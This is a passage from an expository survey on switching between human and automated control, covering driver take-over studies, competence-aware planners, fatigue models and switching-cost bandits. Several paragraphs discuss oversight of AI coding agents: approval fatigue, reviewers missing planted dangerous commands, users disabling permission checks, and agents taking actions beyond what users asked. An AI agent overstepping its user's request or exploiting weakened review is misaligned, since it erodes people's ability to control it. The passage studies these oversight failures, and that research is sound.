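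The average also hides the drivers who matter most for safety. In their lecture slides on the meta-analysis, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) point out that individual drivers can be much slower than the mean, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. Conditions with slower average times also had a wider spread of times (correlation 0.82), so a slow average suggests that some drivers will be very slow.

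Take-over time covers only the first half of a round trip. A driver who was reading has to find their place again after handing back control, and a programmer who answers an agent's question has to pick up the interrupted work. Psychologists use the term "resumption lag" for the delay before the first step of the resumed task. The round-trip cost K should include this lag, but a designer who takes K from take-over studies will leave it out.

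### How much the previous level explains

The meta-analysis allows a rough test of the competence-aware model, because the standard scale of driving automation separates cars by what the driver does before a take-over. At level 2, the driver has to watch the road, which corresponds to supervised autonomy. From level 3, the driver may do something else until the car asks for help, which is closer to unsupervised autonomy. The mean take-over time was 2.14 seconds at level 2 and 2.80 seconds at level 3 and above.

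A planner that stores only the previous level can represent this difference. It adds a smaller cost for human control if that level was "supervised" than if it was "unsupervised", because a driver who was watching is less surprised. Part of the 0.66-second gap arose because studies at the higher levels more often gave drivers another task and more time. But take-over times were still longer at the higher levels in a statistical model that adjusted for urgency, visual tasks and handheld devices.

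Several other differences are larger than this gap, and most of those in the table can arise while the previous level stays the same.

| Comparison within the same studies | Change in mean take-over time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device in the hand | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed, rather than alert with no other task | +1.19 s |
| Visual task without a handheld device | +0.29 s |
| Able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
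| Second take-over, rather than the first | −1.00 s |

The figures for closed eyes and for anticipation each come from five or fewer studies. The figure for handheld devices rests on more evidence, and it is twice the gap between the automation levels. For a car at level 3, the planner would do better using whether the driver is holding a phone than using only the fact that the car was driving itself.

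The faster second take-over is a different problem for the model, because the cost depends on what happened before the last step. The previous level can be the same before both take-overs, yet drivers are one second faster the second time. They had probably learned what the request meant and how to respond. Fatigue would have the opposite effect, and someone taking over for the thirtieth time on a long trip may well be slower again, but a comparison of first and second take-overs can't show that.

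The meta-analysis doesn't cover how take-over time changes with the length of automated driving. Zhang and colleagues expected this and the driver's drowsiness to matter, but left both out because many studies didn't record them. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) traces the old idea that people lose track of an automated process to Bainbridge's "ironies of automation". Automating the routine work leaves people to supervise, but takes away the experience they need to step in when the automation fails. Later research found that reliable automation can make people complacent and less able to understand what the system is doing. A designer who needs to know how fast awareness fades will have to measure it.

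### How people supervise AI agents

The best data on switching in software agents come from the companies that sell the agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, its programming agent, which at the time asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

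Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Anthropic concludes that people change how they oversee the agent as they gain experience. In Basich and colleagues' terms, they move from verified to supervised autonomy.

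This is plausible, but the figures compare users at different stages, and those who disliked automatic approval may have given up before their 750th session. An interruption also shows only that someone was watching at that moment, not what happened during the other 91% of turns. A planner would record the level as "supervised" even for the student who told Dissanayake and colleagues about scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked in the background.

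Figures from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggest that many people found the approval level a nuisance. Users approved 97% of permission prompts. About 62% had bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. User review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those cases the action was approved automatically. Some users had chosen automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

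The competence-aware model leaves out this kind of switch, because its planner chooses the level and the person can only approve, disapprove, override or give no signal. Real users can turn off the approval level altogether. Asking too often may therefore do more harm than the interruptions combined, because the agent may lose the chance to ask about an action that matters.

### Does review get worse with repetition?

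An approval rate of 97% is fine if 97% of the requests are harmless. The rate alone can't show whether people have what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which they stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. To test whether people are still reviewing carefully, researchers need to include requests that a careful reviewer would certainly refuse.

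Anthropic ran such an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Each worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and partway through the session one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

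These results call for caution because Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts with its classifier, and testers with no project of their own at stake may have cared less than real users would. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it randomized how late the dangerous prompt appeared, so the people who reached their fiftieth prompt may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Still, this is the most direct evidence available that the quality of a person's review varies over time, even at the same level of autonomy.

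The testers missed 83% of the dangerous commands even early in the session, and repetition added only another 12 percentage points, so fatigue isn't the main reason they did so badly. The prompts may be at fault. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* observes that they typically show a command but not its effects, so approving a routine-looking script can authorise whatever code is hidden inside. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, argue that passing a decision to a person is ineffective if the person lacks the context, time or expertise to make it. People do object to some kinds of question. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

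The controlled study by Dissanayake and colleagues also suggests that people's ability to catch faulty code depends heavily on what they can see. They had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code with a silent defect that passed the available checks, or code that visibly failed them. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident, because they ran only generic checks or misread the evidence. Their role was the same throughout, but only the visible failures gave them an on-screen sign that they should look harder.

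The evidence over months is less clear. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers of code changes proposed by AI agents through 11,429 reviews over seven months. The reviewers approved 30.1% of the changes in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of the reviews. Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than a justified increase in trust, because reviewers with growing trust would approve more but inspect just as closely.

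That argument is weak, because better code would also attract fewer comments. All four agents in the main comparison received updates during the period. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same months, which suggests that reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general, but the agents may still have improved. The best evidence for habituation is that approval followed each reviewer's own experience more closely than the calendar date. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no measure of the code's quality, so it remains unclear whether reviewers habituated or the agents improved.

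Fewer requests also don't guarantee better review. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on every action separately. Another first set standing rules, which cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. The rules group let through about 60% of the excessive actions, compared with about 40% in the other group. People had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that got through in the rules group.

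The two groups differed in more than the number of prompts, and 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone. But a designer who assumes that review quality depends only on the number of requests would have predicted the opposite result.

### What one stored level can't represent

Suppose an agent has been asking for approval all afternoon. The previous level is "verified" before both the fifth request and the fifty-fifth, so if the task and action are the same, the feedback profile λ, which gives the probability of each response, is also the same. But Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands at the start and 5% later, so one of the two predictions must be wrong.

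A falling catch rate can change the best policy. In the earlier road example, asking for approval costs 2 and prevents all the harm on a hard step. If the reviewer instead catches a share *q* of the mistakes, asking is worth *qh* − 2, where *h* is the harm. If *h* is 20, asking is worth 0.17 × 20 − 2 = 1.4 early in the session and 0.05 × 20 − 2 = −1 after fifty requests. The agent should ask at first, and later either stop asking or find a better way to be checked. A model with a single catch rate gives the same choice at both times.

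Fatigue also undermines one of the policies that a high switching cost favors. With *h* = 6 and a round-trip cost above 20, the best policy in the model was to ask on easy steps as well as hard ones, because that avoids switching. But each request on an easy step may make the reviewer less careful on the next hard one, and the model leaves out that effect.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, puts the loss into a formula. The reviewer's reliability after ℓ requests is

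$$r(\ell)=\max\big(0.2,\;1-0.02\,\max(0,\ell-C)\big)$$

where *C* is the number of requests the person can handle before reliability starts to fall. With C = 25, reliability is 1 up to the 25th request, 0.5 at the 50th and 0.2 from the 65th onward. In a simulation with 125 actions by a coding agent, sending 64% of them for review let through 42% of the dangerous ones, while sending all of them let through 57%. As Turan acknowledges, the result follows from the assumed curve and is not a finding about people. The curve also starts from a perfect reviewer, which Anthropic's testers were very far from being.

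Basich and colleagues acknowledge that the human cost may be non-Markovian, because tiredness and frustration build up over many steps and the previous level covers only one.

### Adding a counter

A designer can add the missing history to the state, as Basich and colleagues did with the previous level. For fading awareness, the designer can add *n*, the number of steps since the person was last involved.

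Suppose that bringing the person in costs *n*, up to 12, and that going back to acting alone costs nothing. On a hard step, acting alone costs 6, and asking a reviewer who catches every mistake costs 2. Asking on both steps of a two-step hard stretch therefore saves 8, before subtracting the cost of bringing the person in.

| Steps since the person was last involved | Cost of bringing the person in | Net gain from asking |
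|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | −2 |
| 12 or more | 12 | −4 |

If this is the last hard stretch of the trip, the car should ask when the person has been away for fewer than eight steps and otherwise carry on alone. A model that stores only the previous level has to use one figure for all four rows. The car will ask every time if the designer enters 6, losing 4 whenever the person has been away for a long time, and will never ask if the designer enters 9.

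The counter also gives the car a reason to ask early, at a small loss, to keep the person informed for later. The original model can't represent this reason. Suppose the person has been away for 10 steps, and a second hard stretch of the same length will begin four easy steps after the first one ends. Asking during the first stretch loses 2 but resets the counter, so the person will have been away for only four steps when the second stretch begins, and asking then gains 4. If the car drives through the first stretch alone, bringing the person in for the second will cost 12, and asking won't be worthwhile. The best policy is therefore to ask both times, for a total gain of 2.

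This counter takes little memory. It is zero whenever the last level was human control, verified autonomy or supervised autonomy, and between 1 and 12 after unsupervised driving. Together, the previous level and the counter have 15 possible values instead of 4, so a problem with 1,000 road states grows from 4,000 pairs to 15,000. Fatigue needs a separate counter, because it depends on how often the system has involved the person rather than how recently. Counting up to 50 requests would multiply the 15,000 by 51, to 765,000, and the counter would also have to fall when the person rests.

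A counter needs no sensors, since the system only has to track its own decisions, but it treats everyone alike. The system will treat a driver who has been watching the road out of interest as having lost track of the traffic, and the student watching YouTube as fully informed.

### Inferring the person's condition

People also tire at different rates. In *Shared Autonomy Systems with Stochastic Operator Models* (2022), Costen, Rigter and colleagues treated the person's condition as a hidden part of the state. At each step, their system chooses whether a person or a machine takes control. It can't directly observe whether the person is alert or tired, so it keeps a probability for each and updates them from the results of the person's work.

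Their main example is a drone that has to take a good photograph at each of four places. An alert person succeeds with probability 0.9, a tired one with probability 0.3, and the drone alone with probability 0.6. For the next photograph, the person is the better choice if the chance that they are alert is above one half. Suppose the system puts that chance at 80%. If the person then takes a bad photograph, Bayes' rule gives

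$$P(\text{alert}\mid\text{bad})=\frac{0.8\times0.1}{0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.7}\approx0.36$$

and the drone should take the next one itself. A good photograph would instead have raised the chance to 92%.

Each task also carries some risk of making the person tired. If there is a 50% chance of being tired after seven tasks, the risk is about 9% per task. Nobody recovers in this example, but the general model lets a person's condition change while someone else is in control, so it can represent both recovery during rest and loss of awareness during long periods of automation.

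The drone experiments also tested the counter. Feng, Wiltsche, Humphrey and Topcu had assumed in 2016 that a person becomes tired after a fixed number of steps, and Costen and colleagues compared a planner of that kind with their own, which infers tiredness from the person's work. When both planners had the correct average for how quickly people tire, inference used only a few per cent less fuel in the simulations. The gap became large when both planners assumed the person would tire after seven tasks and the simulated person tired sooner. The planner with the fixed number kept giving control to the tired person, while the other detected the bad photographs and stopped. Inference is therefore most useful when the designer doesn't know the person's limits, since a counter is nearly good enough when they are known.

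Costen and colleagues found a similar benefit in the computer game Angry Birds, where a skilled or an unskilled program stood in for the human. When their system was unsure which program it had, it did better than a system that assumed an average player. Inferring the player's skill made little difference when nearly all the players were of one kind. A later paper by Costen, Gautier and colleagues, *Multi-Robot Allocation of Assistance from a Shared Uncertain Operator*, extends the approach to several robots that share one person.

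### Observing the person's condition

The contextual model of Mahmud and colleagues assumes that the system can see each operator's condition, so it does not need to infer it. It does, however, include several levels of autonomy and a human cost, and it plans the robot's own actions together with the help it will receive. The model of Costen and colleagues has none of these features. It only chooses who is in control, and each operator, including the robot, follows a fixed policy.

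The ice example shows why it matters to plan the robot's route and the handover together. When the expert is on duty, the expert can steer all the way to the better destination, or the robot can drive to the edge of the ice and hand over only for the crossing. The contextual model chooses the handover at the edge because it uses less of the expert's time. A planner that first works out the robot's route in isolation has the robot avoid the ice and head for the safe destination. It can then reach the better destination only by handing over at the start, before the robot turns off.

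Mahmud and colleagues tested their model on a version of the drone task in which the operator helps several drones and can be available, partly available or busy. The comparison included Costen and colleagues' model, altered to give it access to the operator's condition.

| Model | Task reward | Human cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person does everything | 262.5 | 240.8 | 21.7 |
| Costen and colleagues, condition visible | 285.8 | 178.4 | 107.4 |
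| Original competence-aware model | 260.0 | 143.7 | 116.0 |
| Costen and colleagues, condition visible, with human cost | 227.8 | 52.4 | 174.9 |
| Contextual model | 212.6 | 24.4 | 188.2 |

The contextual model had the lowest task reward of the five but the highest total, because it put much less burden on the operator. Most of the improvement came from accounting for both the operator's condition and the burden on them. Accounting for only the condition gave a total of 107, only the burden gave 116, and both gave 175. Planning the robot's actions and the human help together added another 13.

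In a separate test, the systems had to learn how operators respond. The contextual model eventually chose the best level of autonomy every time, while the original model leveled off at 78% because it averaged over conditions it couldn't tell apart. On eight simulated delivery routes, the contextual model's average cost was 1% to 19% lower than the original's, and it asked the operators about half as many questions. When the weather and time of day stayed fixed in the delivery task, the original model also learned the best levels, but more slowly. When they varied, it chose the best level as little as 70% of the time.

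These were simulations in which the operators' behavior matched the model's assumptions exactly. A system could plausibly detect the conditions involved, such as a busy operator or an unstable connection.

| Approach | What the state holds about the person | How the system knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Basich and colleagues | Level of the last action | Its own record |
| Counter | Steps since involvement, or number of requests | Its own record |
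| Costen and colleagues | Probability of each hidden condition | Results of the person's work |
| Mahmud and colleagues | Condition of each operator, plus shared circumstances | Direct observation |

How well a system can infer tiredness or inattention depends on how much the person's behavior reveals. A bad photograph lowers the probability that the operator is alert from 50% to 12.5%. An ordinary approval is almost no evidence either way, because careful and careless reviewers both approve harmless requests. Even a planted dangerous command wouldn't help much. If fresh reviewers refuse 17% of such commands and tired ones refuse 5%, an approval lowers the probability that the reviewer is fresh only from 50% to 47%. Supervision has the same problem, because a driver who gives no signal may be satisfied or asleep.

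A system would have to monitor how people review as well as what they decide. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking whether review time drops while the approval rate stays constant, or whether review time fails to rise as the agent's work becomes more complex. The system would need to time active reading rather than the delay before a review. Yu and colleagues found that the median delay rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours as reviewers gained experience, and they attribute this mostly to changes sitting in a queue. Measuring only the delay would have made these reviewers appear to be getting more careful.

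## How can a system learn when to switch?

In the examples so far, the planner had nearly every number it needed. But a car with a new owner has to learn on the road how often that person will refuse a request or grab the wheel, and whether the car or the owner drives better in heavy traffic. The levels of autonomy it uses limit what it can learn. For example, a car that never asks for approval gets no evidence about how its owner would answer.

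Learning methods differ in what they treat as unknown. Competence-aware systems start with a full model of the road and learn about the person. The two-layer model, in which a policy chooses who drives, can learn about the road and the drivers together. Neither method learns the switching cost, so the designer has to supply it. If the figure is badly wrong, the system can settle on the wrong policy no matter how much experience it gains.

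### Learning how a person responds

A competence-aware system has to estimate the feedback profile λ, which gives the probability of each human response, and the human transition function τ, which describes what happens when the person takes over. Basich and colleagues use each response, such as an override, to label the state, action and autonomy level that led to it. In their 2022 experiments, a random forest (a predictor that combines many decision trees) learned λ from these labeled examples, so a response at one intersection could change the prediction for similar ones.

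The road-navigation test shows how these estimates affect the choice of level. The human cost is again 10 for human control, 2 for approval, 1 for supervision plus 10 for each override, and 0 for unsupervised driving. Each refusal adds 3. The system starts by assuming that every possible response is equally likely. These figures give the following average costs for one attempt at a move, excluding the cost of the move itself.

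| Level | At the start | Person always agrees | Person always objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Verified | 3.5 | 2 | 5, and the car hasn't moved |
| Supervised | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| Unsupervised | Not yet permitted | 0 | Not permitted |

Asking for approval looks best at the start, even though the system expects half its requests to fail. Once it can predict the person's response, it does better by driving unsupervised where the person would agree and handing over control where the person would object. Basich and colleagues confirm that neither approval nor supervision was ever the best level in their simulations; both were useful only for producing the responses the system learned from.

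### Trying a new level only with permission

To learn whether a higher level would work, the system has to try it, and trying unsupervised driving in the wrong place could kill someone. Basich and colleagues therefore use *gated exploration*. For each action in each state, the system draws a candidate level from those it may already use and the levels adjacent to them. If the candidate isn't already permitted, the system asks the person for permission and adds the level to its autonomy profile κ only if the person agrees.

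For example, a car may at first be allowed to overtake only under human control, with approval or under supervision. After many overtakes on clear days with little traffic, it predicts that the person will almost never override it in those conditions. It then asks to overtake unsupervised in those conditions only.

Basich and colleagues call a system level-safe if it can't use any level that the person would forbid. They prove that a system that starts level-safe remains level-safe under gated exploration, which follows almost directly from the definitions. The guarantee depends on the person's judgment, so it doesn't protect someone who grants permission too readily.

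The system is more likely to draw a level as a candidate if its expected cost is lower. The basic rule gives each level a weight of $e^{-q}$, where *q* is the expected total cost of using it now and planning well afterwards. If two levels have expected costs of 4 and 5, the system draws the first 73% of the time. In their experiments, Basich and colleagues weakened this preference by giving each level a score that rises each time the system passes over it, up to a maximum of 1, and returns to zero when the system draws it. The final weights depend on these scores, so the highest-scoring level is at most 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as the one just drawn.

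No person took part in these experiments, so a numerical rule replaced human permission. The program allowed unsupervised driving once the estimated chance of an override fell below 15% in the navigation test, or below 5% in the test of passing an obstacle. A cautious designer would also want confidence that the true chance was below the threshold. For 95% confidence, the system would need 19 supervised attempts in a row without an override at the 15% threshold, or 59 at the 5% threshold.

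The permission rule mattered more than the costs in these tests. At intersections, every move succeeded and unsupervised driving had no cost, so a planner that minimized only costs would always have driven unsupervised. The simulated person objected to some of those moves because of pedestrians, other vehicles or blocked views. Basich and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the system can stay within limits based on human knowledge without understanding the reasons for them.

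### When learning reaches the best level

A competence-aware system is *level-optimal* when it uses the lowest-cost level for its chosen action in every state, given how the person really responds. Basich and colleagues prove that a system using gated exploration becomes level-optimal in the limit. As responses accumulate, the estimate of λ approaches the true probabilities by the law of large numbers, so another response becomes less likely to change which level is best. Once the expected value of another response falls below a small threshold, the system stops exploring and uses the lowest-cost level it has permission for.

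The theorem has three main conditions, each of which can fail in practice.

| Condition | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Every action in every state keeps occurring | The car learns to avoid a difficult junction and gets no more responses there |
| The person's responses follow fixed probabilities | The person gains trust, or gets tired |
| Permitted levels connect the starting level to the best one | A remote operator can approve moves but can't watch them live, so the car never gets from approval to unsupervised driving |

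The states in the first condition include the previous level. If people respond differently just after a switch, the system has to keep making each kind of switch to learn how they respond. A good policy makes few switches, so these responses are among the last things the system learns.

Basich and colleagues acknowledge that people's responses probably change as they get to know a system. They argue that the responses should eventually stabilize if the system's abilities stay the same, and suggest a training period to speed this up. Their argument covers growing familiarity but not fatigue, which can return every afternoon. The theorem also gives no estimate of how many responses the system needs, so only experiments can show whether the number is tolerable.

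### The delivery robot and the simulated cars

The earliest experiments date from 2020. In Basich and colleagues' first test, a simulated robot delivered packages across a campus with busy crosswalks and closed doors. The doors were blue, green or red. The robot could see the colors but didn't know what they meant, and their meaning varied from building to building. At first, it needed human approval or control at every obstacle.

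The table shows the percentage of actions at each level when the robot repeated the same delivery. An episode is one complete delivery.

| Level | Episode 0 | Episode 25 | Episode 100 | Episode 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised | 41.7 | 12.5 | 81.8 | 87.5 |
| Supervised | 0 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Verified | 45.8 | 12.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Human control | 12.5 | 25.0 | 18.2 | 12.5 |

Approval requests fell from 45.8% of the robot's actions to none by episode 100, and there were still none at episode 150. Supervision rose to half of all actions and then disappeared, as expected when a system can move only to a neighboring level. A person controlled an eighth of the actions at both the start and the end. The robot therefore replaced its requests for approval with unsupervised work.

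By episode 150, after about 275 responses, the robot chose the best level in almost all the states that its policy could reach. Across all states, including those it no longer visited, the share stayed at about 90%. When each delivery had a random start and destination, the robot came close to 100% across the whole campus, but it needed about 450 episodes and 375 responses. This illustrates the first condition of the theorem, because varied deliveries kept taking the robot to places that a fixed route would have missed.

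The same paper tested a car passing an obstacle. The car chose the best level of autonomy in almost 90% of states after fewer than 60 responses, and eventually made the whole manoeuvre unsupervised.

The 2022 navigation test used a map of the area around Amherst, Massachusetts. Four simulated people followed fixed rules but sometimes gave a random response instead. Three followed the rules 80%, 90% and 100% of the time, respectively. The fourth started at 60% and improved by 10 percentage points per trip, to represent someone learning what the car can do.

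The car reached the best level of autonomy in every reachable state with all four people. It needed about twice as many responses from the person who stayed at 80% as from the one who started at 60% and improved, so a poor start did less harm than lasting inconsistency. On one fixed route, fewer than 40 responses lowered both the expected and the average cost. The car also changed its routes to avoid downtown Amherst and the university, where pedestrians and blocked views would have required more help.

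Basich and colleagues compared their system with a car that always drove under supervision and never learned, so its driver kept overriding the same moves on every trip. That is a low standard. A car that handed over control wherever its driver had overridden it before would probably have closed much of the gap, but they didn't test one.

In the 2022 obstacle test, the car needed just over 100 responses to find the best level in all reachable states. Basich and colleagues attribute the slower learning to the stricter limit on overrides.

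None of these experiments tests the switching cost. Neither the main text of the 2022 paper nor its appendix specifies a cost for changing level, and the 2020 paper doesn't report one. The costs in the navigation test depend only on the new level and the person's response. The simulated people also followed rules based on the state and the action, regardless of the previous level. The planner stored the previous level in every state but didn't need it in these tests.

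### When a person seems inconsistent

A person can look inconsistent because the system's state leaves out something the person can see. Suppose a driver takes over from a waiting car whenever another vehicle is behind it, and never otherwise. If there is a vehicle behind half the time and the state doesn't include that, the driver appears to override at random 50% of the time. That is far above the 15% limit, so the car can't get permission to wait unsupervised even when the road behind is empty.

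Basich and colleagues found signs of this problem in override data from two safety drivers in a real prototype car. They compared 11 features of the driving situation with three kinds of override. The strongest correlation was about 0.4 for one driver and 0.55 for the other, so no single feature explained the overrides well. One feature had a weak negative correlation with one kind of override for the first driver, but a positive correlation for the second. A model of one driver's responses could therefore predict another driver's poorly.

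They fix this by letting the system add features to its state as it learns. The system looks for states where it has plenty of responses but can't predict the next one with confidence. It then searches the features it has recorded but not used, and tests on separate data whether including one would improve its predictions enough. In the example, it would add the vehicle behind as a feature, which would split the driver's override rate into 0% and 100%.

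In simulated obstacle tests, this method found the right level of autonomy in all or nearly all the states the car visited, with fewer than 50 responses. It did so for three invented drivers: one who distrusted the car in bad weather, one who felt pressure from traffic behind, and one in a hurry. Without the extra features, the car learned to leave much of the manoeuvre to the person, which was right in some conditions and wrong in others.

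Adding features also increases the number of states, and each state needs its own evidence unless the predictor can generalize. The method helps only with features the car already records, so it couldn't detect that a driver is tired unless some sensor reading reflected it.

### Learning about the drivers and the road

Competence-aware systems assume that the road model is correct. Balazadeh, De and colleagues (2020) drop that assumption in *Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team*. Their algorithm starts without a model of how each driver chooses actions or how the road responds, and has to learn both while deciding who drives. The paper, published in a journal in 2022, revises the one in which Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues introduced the two-layer model.

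The system learns by recording how often each driver takes each action in each state, and how often each action leads to each next state, whoever took it. Around each observed frequency, it keeps a *confidence set*, the range of probabilities still consistent with the data. The width of this set is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes about four times as many observations.

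Before each drive, the algorithm works out the cheapest switching policy under the most favorable probabilities in these sets:

$$v_t(s,d)=\min_{d'}\Big[c_c(d')+c_x(d',d)+\min_{p_{d'}}\sum_a p_{d'}(a\mid s)\Big(c'(s,a)+\min_{p}\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v_{t+1}(s',d')\Big)\Big]$$

This is the earlier two-layer recursion with two extra minimizations, one over the new driver's possible behavior and one over the road's. As before, $c_c$ is the cost of control, $c_x$ the switching cost and $c'$ the cost on the road. The algorithm solves it by dynamic programming, working backwards from the last step.

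This optimism makes the system explore. Suppose driving onto grass has a cost of 2, and the machine has done so 30% of the time on a certain kind of road, for an average cost of 0.6. Many drives have shown that the person's average cost there is 0.5. If the evidence still allows the machine's true rate to be 20%, its optimistic cost is only 0.4, so the system lets it drive again. If it keeps driving onto the grass 30% of the time, the confidence set narrows until it excludes every rate below 25%, and the person then keeps control.

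A switching cost makes such trials rarer. The optimistic saving in this example is 0.1 per step, so if switching to the machine and back costs 0.2, the machine gets a trial only on stretches longer than two steps.

The usual measure of such an algorithm is its *regret*, the extra cost it has incurred compared with the best switching policy from the start. Balazadeh and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the regret after *T* steps is at most of order

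$$L\,|S|\sqrt{|A|\,T}$$

apart from logarithmic factors, where *L* is the number of steps in a drive, |S| the number of states and |A| the number of actions. Four times as many steps at most double this bound, so the bound on the average regret per step halves. Because the total cost includes the switching cost, the regret does too.

Treating drivers and road as separate unknowns improves the bound when there are many teams, because what one car learns about the road also helps the others. UCRL2, a standard algorithm, treats driver and road as one unknown. For ten teams on the test road, which has roughly 1,900 states, the formulas suggest that the separate method's bound is less than half that of UCRL2, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a single team, the separate method doesn't improve the bound. Its bound depends on the number of actions where UCRL2's depends on the number of drivers,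 so it is higher with three actions and two drivers.

### The lane-driving test

The simulated road had three lanes, and each drive lasted ten steps. The penalty was 2 for driving onto grass, 4 for hitting a stone and 10 for hitting another car. Balazadeh and colleagues had trained the machine on drives that began without traffic. A program played the human driver by estimating the penalty for each cell ahead, with some random error, and steering for the lowest. The machine drove better than the simulated human on empty roads but worse in traffic.

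Over 20,000 drives, the algorithm learned to let the machine drive on empty roads and to switch to the simulated person as traffic grew. Its regret grew more and more slowly, about as slowly as UCRL2's, while the regret of either driver alone grew at a steady rate. When the algorithm shared what it learned about the road across ten teams, each with a different simulated person, its regret was much lower than UCRL2's.

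In the main version of the test, each step of human control had a cost of 0.2 and each switch had a cost of 0.1. Switching to the person for one step and then back to the machine therefore had a total cost of 0.4, which was worthwhile if it made a collision at least four percentage points less likely. When Balazadeh and colleagues set both costs to zero, the algorithm switched to the person more often in heavy traffic.

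That comparison can't show how much of the change came from the switching cost, because the cost of control went to zero at the same time. Traffic also stayed at the same level throughout 83% to 91% of ten-step drives, depending on the level, so the algorithm had little reason to change drivers partway through because of traffic. A second test, on a standard problem called RiverSwim, set both costs to zero.

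A weakness of the original two-layer model is that it assumes people drive as well just after a handover as they do later. Balazadeh and colleagues note that their theoretical results still hold if each driver's behavior depends on who was in control before, provided that the algorithm keeps separate confidence sets for the two cases. But evidence about newly arrived drivers is again scarce. If a person takes over once per drive and then steers for five steps, the algorithm gets one observation of them as a new arrival and four after they have settled in.

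The main objection to using the algorithm on a real road is how it explores. It may give the wheel to a driver because it has little data on that driver in heavy traffic, without requiring anyone's approval. Gated exploration prevents this, but its convergence theorem doesn't limit how poorly the system performs while it learns. An engineer could combine the two by letting the optimistic algorithm choose only among drivers that a person has approved for each situation. The regret bound would then be relative to the best approved policy, which may not be the best policy overall.

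### Why switching costs can make learning harder

Researchers have studied the effect of switching costs on learning most precisely in bandit problems, where the learner's options correspond to the arms described earlier. In the *adversarial* version, an opponent sets the cost of every option at every step in advance and can choose the costs that are hardest for the learner. Regret here is the learner's extra cost compared with using the single best option, chosen in hindsight, at every step.

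*Bandits with Switching Costs* (2013), by Dekel and colleagues, describes how regret grows with the number of steps *T*. The table leaves out logarithmic factors and the number of options.

| What the learner sees | Switching is free | Each switch costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The cost of every option | √T | √T |
| Only the cost of the option it chose | √T | T^(2/3) |

Over a million steps, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. The growth rate rises from √T to T^(2/3) only when the learner has to switch to get information and each switch carries a penalty. If the learner sees how well every option performs, it can compare them without switching, and if switching carries no penalty, it can try each option as often as it likes.

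A simple method achieves the higher rate by dividing the *T* steps into blocks of length *B* and keeping the same option throughout each block. It makes at most T/B switches, but its regret on the task grows to about √(TB) because it makes fewer decisions. The table shows the number of switches and the regret for a million steps and two options, without constant factors.

| Block length | Regret on the task | Most switches | Total |
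|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 100 | 100,100 |

The two parts balance when *B* is the cube root of *T*, and each is then T^(2/3). An algorithm published in 2012 already guaranteed this rate, and Dekel and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (2026) refined the rate to (T/log T)^(2/3), which grows slightly more slowly.

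This result doesn't apply directly when outcomes follow fixed probabilities. If an option's average cost never changes, it doesn't matter when the learner tries it. A learner that needs 100 trials of each of two options can do them in two blocks with a single switch, instead of alternating and switching 199 times. It can also double the block length as it goes and drop the worse option once the evidence is clear. Over a million steps, this takes fewer than 40 switches. The two-layer algorithm has regret of order √T even with switching costs because it also assumes that the drivers and the road follow fixed probabilities.

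An adversary can make long blocks uninformative by raising and lowering the costs of all the options together. If the learner tries one option while costs are low and the other while they are high, it can't tell whether the option or the timing made the difference. The most informative comparisons are those just before and just after a switch, so the learner has to keep switching. In each block, the algorithm in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* switches at a random time and compares average costs over windows of different lengths around the switch.

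People fall between these two cases. They get tired and their trust changes, but they don't plan their responses to confuse a machine. If a car tested approval every morning and supervision every afternoon, the driver's fatigue could look like an effect of the autonomy level. Varying the order would separate the two, but it would require more handovers.

A system can sometimes learn without switching. While a person is driving, the car can calculate what it would have done and compare that with the person's choice. This comparison provides some of the information in the top row of the first table, but it doesn't show how the person would have responded to a request or where the car's own choices would have led.

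### Charging a learner for each change

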